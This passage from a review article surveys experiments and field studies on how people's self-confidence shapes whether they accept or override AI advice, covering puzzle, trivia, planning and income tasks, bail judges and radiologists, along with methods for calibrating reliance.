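When a team was wrong and at least one AI gave the right answer, the team kept its wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. When a team was right, the AIs led it to switch to a wrong answer 1.7% of the time. These figures exclude teams that switched from one wrong answer to another. When teams did not know the answer and had to work out which AI to believe, they chose wrongly about one time in six.

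The low overall rate of missed help also hides a large effect of confidence:

| Cases where the team was wrong and an AI had the right answer | Number of cases | Team kept its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 998 | 3.9% |
| Team unsure | 820 | 1.1% |
| Team confident | 178 | 16.9% |
| One AI gave the same wrong answer as the team | 31 | 64.5% |
| One AI gave the same wrong answer and the team was confident | 21 | 81.0% |

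Teams were unsure in most of these cases and risked little by taking an AI's answer. Confident teams accounted for under a fifth of the cases but about 30 of the 39 misses. Confidence also seemed to help teams keep right answers. The AIs misled confident teams 1.3% of the time and unsure teams 8.8% of the time, though the second figure represents only three cases. The contests were observational, so these differences may partly reflect which questions made teams confident.

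About half of the misses came from the 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's mistake while the other had the right answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. That may be too harsh, because keeping an answer that an AI had confirmed was usually correct. Their counts imply that when the AIs disagreed and one of them backed the team, the team was right at least 183 times, compared with these 31 misses.

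The same habit would be much riskier for an overseer whose AI systems tend to make the same mistakes she does. When she was wrong and one system corrected her, a second would often confirm her answer, so she would have the most reason to feel sure when she should accept the correction.

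## Experiments on how AI help changes people's confidence in themselves

The experiments so far treated self-confidence as something people bring to a decision, but working with an AI system can change it. An overseer may judge her own ability differently after a month than at the start. Her confidence in answers she gives with the AI's help can change, and this partly reflects her trust in the AI. So can her confidence in what she could do alone, which the cutoff rule compares with the system's accuracy. The largest effects in this section's experiments are on confidence in AI-assisted answers, but overrides depend on people's confidence in what they could do alone.

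### Surer answers with a chatbot's help

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive but wrong answer to others, and to explain each answer briefly. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

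Afterwards, people who had worked alone rated their confidence in their answers at 65% on average, and those with the chatbot at 77%. The difference in accuracy was much smaller. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, and those with the chatbot got about 51% right overall (71.0% when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong). Overconfidence was therefore about 20 percentage points without the chatbot and about 26 with it. People who happened to face more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

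Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they did not measure scrutiny directly, and someone could read a wrong explanation carefully and still find it convincing. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one that comes to mind first, so many people who followed it might have given the same answer without the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better than the 80% figure, although it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot.

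In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how selectively people followed advice. In the third, with 450 people, one group earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group.

| Share of puzzles people got right | Alone | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
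|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles without the chatbot. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 19 points in the paid group and 12 points in the other group, so there is no sign that it harmed paid participants less. This comparison is rough because each person in the third experiment solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

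People in the third experiment also rated their confidence in each answer. Their confidence averaged 82% with the chatbot available and 78% without it, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, the odds that an answer was right were 22% higher for each ten-point increase in confidence.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An overseer who doubts both her own answer and the system's can sometimes decline to decide, for example by passing the case to someone else. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they didn't know.

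The researchers chose these questions because the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. In the others, they saw wrong answers it had given earlier. These appeared on request, except in the last experiment, where they appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

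| Experiment | Money at stake | Said "I don't know": without AI | With AI | Answered correctly: without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
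| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so people given AI advice lost about two-thirds of the answers they would have got right alone. Some may have abandoned an answer they had in mind, while others may have consulted the AI before trying to remember. Methods that require people to answer first are meant to prevent them from consulting the AI too early.

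Financial incentives helped a little. With them, participants asked for AI advice less often (in the third experiment, 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and were right more often when they had access to it. But the payment rule implies that participants with AI in that experiment lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of incentives on saying "I don't know". It did not in any of the three experiments, and access to AI had a much larger effect than the incentives.

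The second experiment also measured confidence. With no money at stake, participants without AI were 29.6% confident on average and got 28% of the questions right. Those with AI were 75.9% confident but got 10% right.

The choice of questions limits what this contrast can show. Anyone who relies on a source that is right three-quarters of the time will look very overconfident on questions picked because the source gets them wrong. Participants never learned the right answers, so they had little reason to suspect that the AI did so badly on these questions. The experiments show that people who are given an AI answer rarely say "I don't know", even on questions where many would otherwise say it. They don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general, or that answering would be a mistake if the AI were usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether a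 reliable AI would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. The newer models they checked often answered most of these questions correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest.

### Advice assigned at random

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, by Clara Colombatto, Sean Rintel and Lev Tankelevitch, reports two preregistered experiments in which participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before and after planning each one, they separately rated their confidence in their own ability to plan it and in the AI's information.

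In the first experiment, 200 people could ask ChatGPT for a plan, and they did for 81% of events. In the researchers' statistical model, participants had about five times the odds of requesting a plan if their confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, and about a fifth of the odds if their self-confidence was one standard deviation higher. The two beliefs mattered about equally, which fits the switching rule from the plant simulators better than the chess experiment, where only self-confidence seemed to guide whether players accepted the AI's moves. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the chess players had little basis for judging the AI because it offered moves without reasoning.

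Participants who declined the AI's plan became more confident in themselves after finishing their own. They may have learned that they could manage alone, or they may have been justifying their choice. To separate the effect of advice from the effect of choosing it, the researchers randomly assigned 300 new participants to receive either ChatGPT's plan for the second and third events or no advice.

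Advice raised people's confidence in the AI. Average self-confidence after the task was the same with or without advice, after adjusting for how confident people had been beforehand. But people's ratings after the task depended less on their earlier ratings if they had received advice. The estimates imply that advice raised self-confidence by about a tenth of a standard deviation in people who started one standard deviation below average, and lowered it by the same amount in people who started one standard deviation above average.

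Colombatto and colleagues conclude that exposure to advice raises self-confidence. That seems true only of people who were unsure to begin with, and the statistical evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.042). The increase also did not last. Everyone planned the fourth event alone, and the group that had received advice was no more confident about it than the other group.

The researchers had also removed three important steps from the AI's plans. People who worked alone included 24.7% of these steps in their own plans, compared with 17.9% for those who saw the AI's version. Yet plans written with the AI's advice were more complete overall, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model plan instead of 43.5%. An overseer could easily make the same mistake. When the AI's output is better than what she would have written, she has good reason to feel confident in it, but she also becomes less likely to think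 of what it leaves out.

### Drifting towards the AI's stated confidence

Many AI systems report how confident they are in each answer. Li and colleagues tested whether people's confidence in themselves moves toward the confidence an AI reports. They asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, occupation and education. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, and 40 alone again. In the middle stage, they gave each answer and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's, so these ratings measured confidence in their own judgement.

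The AI was right 80% of the time and its stated confidence also averaged 80%, so it was well calibrated. Participants were right 64% of the time. Their self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence in the middle stage and remained closer to it in the last stage, when the AI was no longer available, but their accuracy did not change. The shift in self-confidence was similar whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

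Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Their self-confidence drifted less, and by the last stage its distance from the AI's confidence was no longer clearly different from what it had been at the start. Among participants who got no feedback, self-confidence was still clearly closer to the AI's in the last stage than at the start.

Because every participant worked with the AI, the experiment cannot rule out that people grew more confident with practice. Li and colleagues reply that some people who began more confident than the AI became less so. But people who give unusually high ratings tend to give more typical ones later, with or without an AI. The AI is still a plausible cause, since earlier experiments found that people's confidence levels moved closer together when they saw each other's confidence.

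If the AI caused people's confidence to move towards its own, this could make their calibration worse even though the AI's was good. A stated confidence of 80% was accurate for the AI but far too high for someone who is right 64% of the time. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level took them further from their own accuracy. More accurate people were slightly more confident in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation was close to zero in the other two stages. The more an AI outperforms its overseer, the further this kind of drift could raise her confidence above her ability.

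### Skill after a month of AI help

Self-confidence can also become too high because skill declines. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

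The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the decline came from participants mistaking fake items for real ones.

Both measurements behind this decline came straight after a conversation with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study started. Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, is a better test of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be due to chance. Rani and colleagues therefore suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains part of the larger decline, and that people partly recovered between sessions. No group did the same task without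 AI, so boredom with the study could also have contributed.

The researchers also asked participants whether the chatbot had taught them to tell true from false. Eighteen of the 67 (27%) began as sceptics and later said it had. One of them complained in the first session that the AI didn't cite its sources, but by week four said it had taught them to cross-check stories. Rani and colleagues think these people gained confidence while losing skill. But the accuracy figures are averages for all 67 participants, so they don't show that these 18 got worse.

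Other participants noticed that they were doing less. The researchers classed 14 people as becoming dependent, including one who described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. But these categories are loose, because the paper also quotes this person as an example of growing scepticism towards the AI.

Other evidence also suggests that AI help can weaken skills. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they retained. It contrasts this with calculators and spreadsheets, which sped up narrow tasks without such a decline and left the reasoning to the student. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study in which doctors who had worked with AI became worse at finding abnormalities in colonoscopies without it. An overseer who only approves an AI's work gets little practice at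 doing it herself, and she may not notice her skills weakening because the output she approves remains good.

### Effects on later overrides

To see how these changes affect overrides, suppose the reviewer whose system is right 95% of the time checks 400 statements. She follows the cutoff rule, keeping her own answer whenever she is more than 95% sure of it and otherwise accepting the system's.

At first she is that sure of 40 answers, 39 of which are right. Suppose her self-confidence then gradually rises, and she becomes equally sure of another 80 answers, of which 68 are right. Or suppose her confidence stays the same but her accuracy on the original 40 falls by 15 percentage points, about as much as in the MIT experiment.

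| | Answers she is sure of | Share of those that are right | Final verdicts right, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | – | – | 380 |
| Reviewer at first | 40 | 97.5% | 381 |
| More confidence, same skill | 120 | 89.2% | 373 |
| Same confidence, less skill | 40 | 82.5% | 375 |

Either change turns a small improvement on the system into a loss. The second is harder to detect, because she overrides on the same grounds as before. Losing skill may also make her worse at telling which of her answers are right, since that ability depends on the same evidence as her accuracy.

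Li and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Among the 90 people in their experiment who received the AI's advice and made the final decision, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected the AI's correct answers more often (a correlation of 0.34), accepted its wrong answers less often (−0.23), and made less accurate final decisions (−0.22). These correlations compare different people, some of whom were probably overconfident before they used the AI. None of these experiments followed the same people to see whether AI help changed their self-confidence and whether that change affected how often they later overrode the AI.

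AI help can also raise trust in the system, which may lead to fewer overrides. In Colombatto and colleagues' second experiment, advice raised average confidence in the AI but not average self-confidence, so the gap between the two shifted in the AI's favour. A reviewer who responds this way, or who realizes that her skills have faded, may stop overriding the system altogether. Her final score would then be the system's 380, better than in either of the miscalibrated cases, but she would no longer catch the rare, serious errors that may be the main reason for having an overseer.

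## Trials of methods for correcting reliance

Researchers have tried to correct reliance by changing what people believe about themselves, what they believe about the AI, the steps they follow, or who makes the decision. Many of these trials aim mainly to reduce over-reliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that reducing it should become central to research on language models. But under-reliance often rises when over-reliance falls, so a method's effect on both matters.

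### Calibrating people's confidence in themselves

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) used the income-prediction task that Li and colleagues later adopted. They first tested three ways of matching people's confidence to their accuracy, with 241 participants working without AI. One group had to say which details favoured the opposite answer and why their own might be wrong. Another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third made 20 practice predictions, learned after each whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident, and then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

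Considering the opposite and getting feedback both improved calibration compared with a group that did neither, but betting did not. All three methods made people's predictions more accurate.

Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback method on 117 people who worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Participants who had received the feedback under-relied on the AI less than those who had not, but over-relied about as much. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. This reduced their errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, and increased them when it was not.

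The fall in under-reliance may have little to do with how people used the AI. Ma and colleagues count any wrong final answer after right advice as under-reliance, so people who get more answers right on their own appear to under-rely less. The feedback group had practised on 20 extra cases with known answers, and their first answers were more accurate than the other group's. When people initially disagreed with the AI, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

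After the feedback session, these participants were right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, slightly more often than the AI, so the AI did not outperform them either. The tutorial tested by He and colleagues showed people their own mistakes. Many of its participants were less accurate than the AI, and its results were mixed.

### Showing how confident the AI is

Telling people how accurate an advisor was hardly changed how they used its advice in Zonca and colleagues' experiments. In another of Ma and colleagues' experiments, with 94 people, displaying the AI's confidence in each answer lowered over-reliance but raised under-reliance, and final accuracy did not change significantly.

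The effect may depend on how good the AI is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people classify distorted photographs with help from an AI that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. About half saw only the AI's top answer, and the others saw its confidence in each of 16 categories, shown in shades of green.

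With the most accurate AI, the display raised the odds that people's final answer was right by 14%, even though it lowered the odds that they changed their first answer by 30%. With the least accurate AI, it lowered the odds of a right answer by 23% and raised the odds of a change by 56%. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that this AI's confidence was badly calibrated and misled people. The result for the most accurate AI is encouraging for overseers whom the AI outperforms, but the display also showed the AI's alternative answers, which may have helped as much as its confidence did. The experiment did not measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

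People may be able to learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence when it is misleading. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether each of 50 answers from an AI was right. The AI was supposedly identifying the most common colour in a cloud of dots, but the colours were equally common, so its stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each judgement, participants found out whether they were correct.

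When the AI was usually right when it reported high confidence, participants rejected 28% of its right answers in the first ten trials and 10% in the last ten, and the share of its wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. People who worked with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. But when the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence, 44% of participants had still not learned the pattern late in the experiment, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

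An overseer would find this harder to learn. Li and Steyvers' participants had no opinion of their own to defend, and their AI was wrong half of the time, which gave them about 25 errors to learn from in 50 trials. An AI that is right 95% of the time would make two or three errors over the same number of trials.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the same idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

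Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. Buçinca and colleagues call the last three designs "cognitive forcing functions". The percentages below are for identifying the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
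| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The study gives no figure for under-reliance, but the AI was right in three-quarters of cases, so the averages imply that participants' accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. This loss apparently offset most of what they gained by following wrong advice less often.

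The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that answering first worked better than waiting. Answering first gives an outmatched overseer a confidence rating that the AI's answer has not influenced, which the cutoff rule requires. But she may then stick to her own answer. In Lee and colleagues' study, students always rated companies before seeing a more accurate AI's rating, and they accepted its advice only a third of the time.

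### When less over-reliance makes decisions worse

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had all 400 participants answer before seeing any advice, and then tested whether changing the advice would help further. The advice came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers arranged for much of it to be wrong. One group saw the advice with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw it with highlights on the words the model had been unsure about. A third group saw the model's reasoning without its final answer, which they had to work out themselves. A comparison group saw the advice unchanged.

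Participants answered law school admission questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar. In the figures below, participants count as relying on the advice in the bean task if they moved their estimates more than halfway towards it.

| | Over-reliance, law questions | Under-reliance, law questions | Over-reliance, beans | Under-reliance, beans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice unchanged | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
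| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Final answer withheld | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

Only the reminder lowered both errors, and only on the law questions. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

A method can reduce over-reliance and still make decisions worse, as withholding the answer did on the bean task. Over-reliance fell by 16 percentage points, but under-reliance rose by 35. The rise was not statistically significant by this measure. When the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, under-reliance rose significantly, from 9% to 33%.

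Suppose the reviewer from the earlier examples makes the two errors in her 110 disagreements with the system at the rates in the bean columns.

| | Right verdicts she rejects, out of 95 | Wrong verdicts she accepts, out of 15 | Final verdicts right, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice unchanged | 19 | 9 | 367 |
| Final answer withheld | 52 | 7 | 336 |

She avoids about two wrong acceptances but adds 33 wrong rejections. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict were about 14 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

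A method can leave the reviewer with fewer right verdicts even if it lowers over-reliance by more than it raises under-reliance. On the law questions, highlighting lowered over-reliance by 18 points and raised under-reliance by 14. At those rates, her total would fall from 354 right verdicts to 344, because each point of under-reliance loses her about six times as many as a point of over-reliance. If the system were right 99% of the time, the ratio would be 33 to one. The assumption that reducing over-reliance improves decisions is therefore least safe when the system is much better than its overseer.

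### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI that withholds advice when it is unsure would give its overseer less wrong advice, but this might also change how she treats the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this second effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

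The AI advised one group on every decision but gave the other group no advice on two of the middle four. The researchers told the second group that the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to help, but they picked the two decisions at random. They then compared how often each group accepted advice on the last two decisions, where the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen.

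| Advice accepted on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. The reaction to abstention depended on how skilled people thought they were, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on how well they chose without advice. Abstention therefore made the most self-confident people more receptive, apparently by preventing a decline in how often they accepted advice. When these people had started with a bad option, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. With abstention, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

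Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that abstention gave confident people a rest from weighing the AI's advice against their own judgement. These people did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

The experiment could not measure over-reliance because all of the advice was good. Accepting more advice did not always improve decisions, since many participants had already chosen a good option. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that abstention helped confident people reach good final choices more often.

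### Letting the AI decide who answers

The reviewer could also give up the case-by-case decision. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared people delegating tasks to an AI with the AI delegating tasks to people. Participants labelled 100 photographs, choosing from ten options for each. Those who could delegate decided for each image whether to answer themselves or use the AI's answer without seeing it.

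In the reverse arrangement, the AI labelled an image itself if its confidence in its best answer was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise passed the image to a person. The researchers calculated the result of this arrangement afterwards by pairing the AI with each of 146 people who had labelled every image.

| Who answers | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|
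| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People, who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI, which can delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the images | 89.9% |

Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone, so even people who were much less accurate than the AI usually improved its results. When the researchers made the images blurrier, the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people's to 48%, but the AI could still reach about 63% by delegating.

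Reluctance to use the AI does not seem to explain why people delegated badly. In another experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4, and they delegated more often when they were less certain. When the researchers advised them to delegate every image they rated below 4, the share they delegated rose from 13% to 34%. Accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%. Applying the same rule automatically produced 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

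Fügener and colleagues conclude that people misjudged which images they could label. People's average certainty closely followed difficulty on images that at least 70% of them labelled correctly, but was almost unrelated to difficulty on harder images. As a result, people delegated nearly at random on the images where they most needed help.

Misjudged ability may not be the whole explanation. People who chose to answer an image they had rated 4 were right 87% of the time. If people had been equally accurate on such images under automatic delegation, and the AI had been right on 77% of the images it received, overall accuracy would have been about 84%. The AI may have done worse on images that people found hard. The researchers also suspect that some participants claimed full certainty to keep their images from going to the AI.

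Feedback did not help in another experiment, in which some participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the right answer after every image. They delegated 12.4% of images, compared with 12.0% without feedback, and accuracy was about 54% in both groups. At least half of the people in each group delegated no more than one image in 100, although delegating every image would have made most of them more accurate. These participants did much worse than those in the earlier experiments, so some may not have been trying hard.

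If the AI decides which cases to delegate to people, they don't have to judge their own ability. But they see only the cases the AI is unsure about, so they can't catch its confident mistakes. If those mistakes include the rare, serious errors, this arrangement could raise average accuracy while removing the human check on those errors.

### Methods that need known answers

People overseeing an AI that outperforms them often work on cases where nobody can tell them the right answer. This rules out methods that need known answers during that work, but not methods that need them only when developers set up the system.

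| Method | When it needs known answers |
|---|---|
| Feedback on one's own confidence | After each practice case |
| Learning to read the AI's confidence | After each case |
| Displaying the AI's confidence | During testing, to check its calibration |
| AI that abstains when unsure | During testing, to check that it abstains on the right cases |
| AI that delegates to people | During testing, to measure its calibration and people's accuracy |
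| Considering the opposite, answering first, waiting, or a reminder to verify | Never |

There is little evidence that the methods that don't require known answers help overseers whom the AI outperforms. Considering the opposite improved calibration, but Ma and colleagues tested it only on people working without an AI. Forcing designs left overall accuracy about the same, and the reminder helped on only one of two tasks.

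Developers could train overseers on older or simpler cases with known answers. But in Fügener and colleagues' experiments, people's certainty tracked difficulty on easy images but not on hard ones. Practice on easy cases might therefore make an overseer's confidence more accurate mainly where it was already fairly accurate, and could make her more confident on hard cases, where her confidence is unreliable.

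## Field studies: overrides by judges, radiologists, recruiters and programmers

People who oversee AI at work usually know more about the task than the volunteers in most experiments, and they may have information the system lacks. Field studies show whether these advantages make their overrides better, but the studies rarely measure self-confidence, so researchers have to infer its role from what people decide.

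### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

In the United States, bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judge saw the scores in a report that also included information the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges and signs of mental illness. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, and they could overrule the algorithm for any reason.

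The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

A judge who assesses risk accurately might still overrule the algorithm because she prefers to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct in that group with misconduct among the 80% with the lowest risk scores. But judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody could observe whether these defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

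The researchers got around this by relying on the fact that, within a given shift, the city assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so all the judges saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released. They then repeated the procedure for defendants below various risk scores to estimate how well the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

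An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure is imprecise (standard error 14 points).

Experienced judges appear to have done worse than chance at choosing whom to release. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct. The 14.7% estimate could be off by a point or two, so the true difference between released and detained defendants may be much smaller.

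The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. The researchers compared judges who had at least a 90% probability of underperforming it with all the others. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and had similar years of experience. They also used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they seemed to differ in how they used information it didn't have.

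The weaker judges were less likely to release people who lived out of state or had no telephone number, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges showed no such drop. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

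All of these judges had information that the algorithm lacked, which can justify overruling a more accurate system, but most of them lost accuracy when they departed from it. An overseer therefore also has to know which parts of that information matter.

Angelova and colleagues did not measure the judges' self-confidence. Overconfidence could explain why so many kept making harmful overrides, but so could a lack of feedback. A detained defendant cannot fail to appear in court, so a judge never learns that a detention was unnecessary. When a released defendant is arrested again, the case usually goes to a different judge. The weaker judges may have had no way to learn that their overrides were worse than their colleagues'.

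Studies of other professions have produced mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse employees. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

### Blame for visible mistakes

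A judge who releases someone against a recommendation may be blamed if that person commits a crime. This gives judges a reason to follow recommendations that is unrelated to trust or self-confidence. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of this in Kentucky, where judges already saw algorithmic predictions of each defendant's risk before the state added recommendations.

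From June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges not set money bail (payment required for release from jail) for defendants whose predicted risk was low or moderate. The state did not change how it calculated risk. Decisions not to set money bail for these defendants rose by about 50% relative to high-risk cases, which had no such recommendation.

The recommendations may not have caused all of this rise, because the policy also told judges to consider the predictions. Albright estimates that judges already used the predictions in about 80% of cases before the policy. After adjusting for the other 20%, she concludes that the recommendations alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

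Albright suggests that a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to whoever designed the recommendation. It should not change the judge's estimate of the risk if she already has the prediction it is based on. Albright did not measure judges' fear of blame or their self-confidence. Judges may also have taken the policy as a sign of how lenient the state wanted them to be. In either case, acceptance rose although the judges had no new reason to think the algorithm was accurate.

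Fear of blame cannot explain all the overrides in Angelova and colleagues' study. It might lead a judge to detain someone the algorithm would release. But the judges in that city also released more than half of the people the algorithm recommended detaining, which exposed them to more blame if something went wrong.

### A hotline with faulty scores

Overseers can sometimes see the facts that a system has got wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline whose staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A tool used administrative records to score the likelihood that the children involved would come to harm. A software fault made it display wrong scores in some cases, and staff were less likely to follow those than correct ones.

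According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the fault affected information about families' previous involvement with child-welfare services, and staff could look up the correct records. They might therefore have made better decisions without noticing that a score was wrong. The study analysed real decisions and offers no direct evidence of how confident staff felt.

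This is one of the more encouraging results for human oversight, especially since many of the errors were mild. The staff needed only their own access to the facts and did not have to predict harm better than the tool. That access would not help against a system that has the right records but draws the wrong conclusion, unless the overseer can spot the flaw in its reasoning.

### Radiologists and fact-checkers

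Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues compared how accurately more than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without help from an AI trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring says that the AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists. Those radiologists could have improved by copying it. Yet on average, access to the AI had no effect on accuracy.

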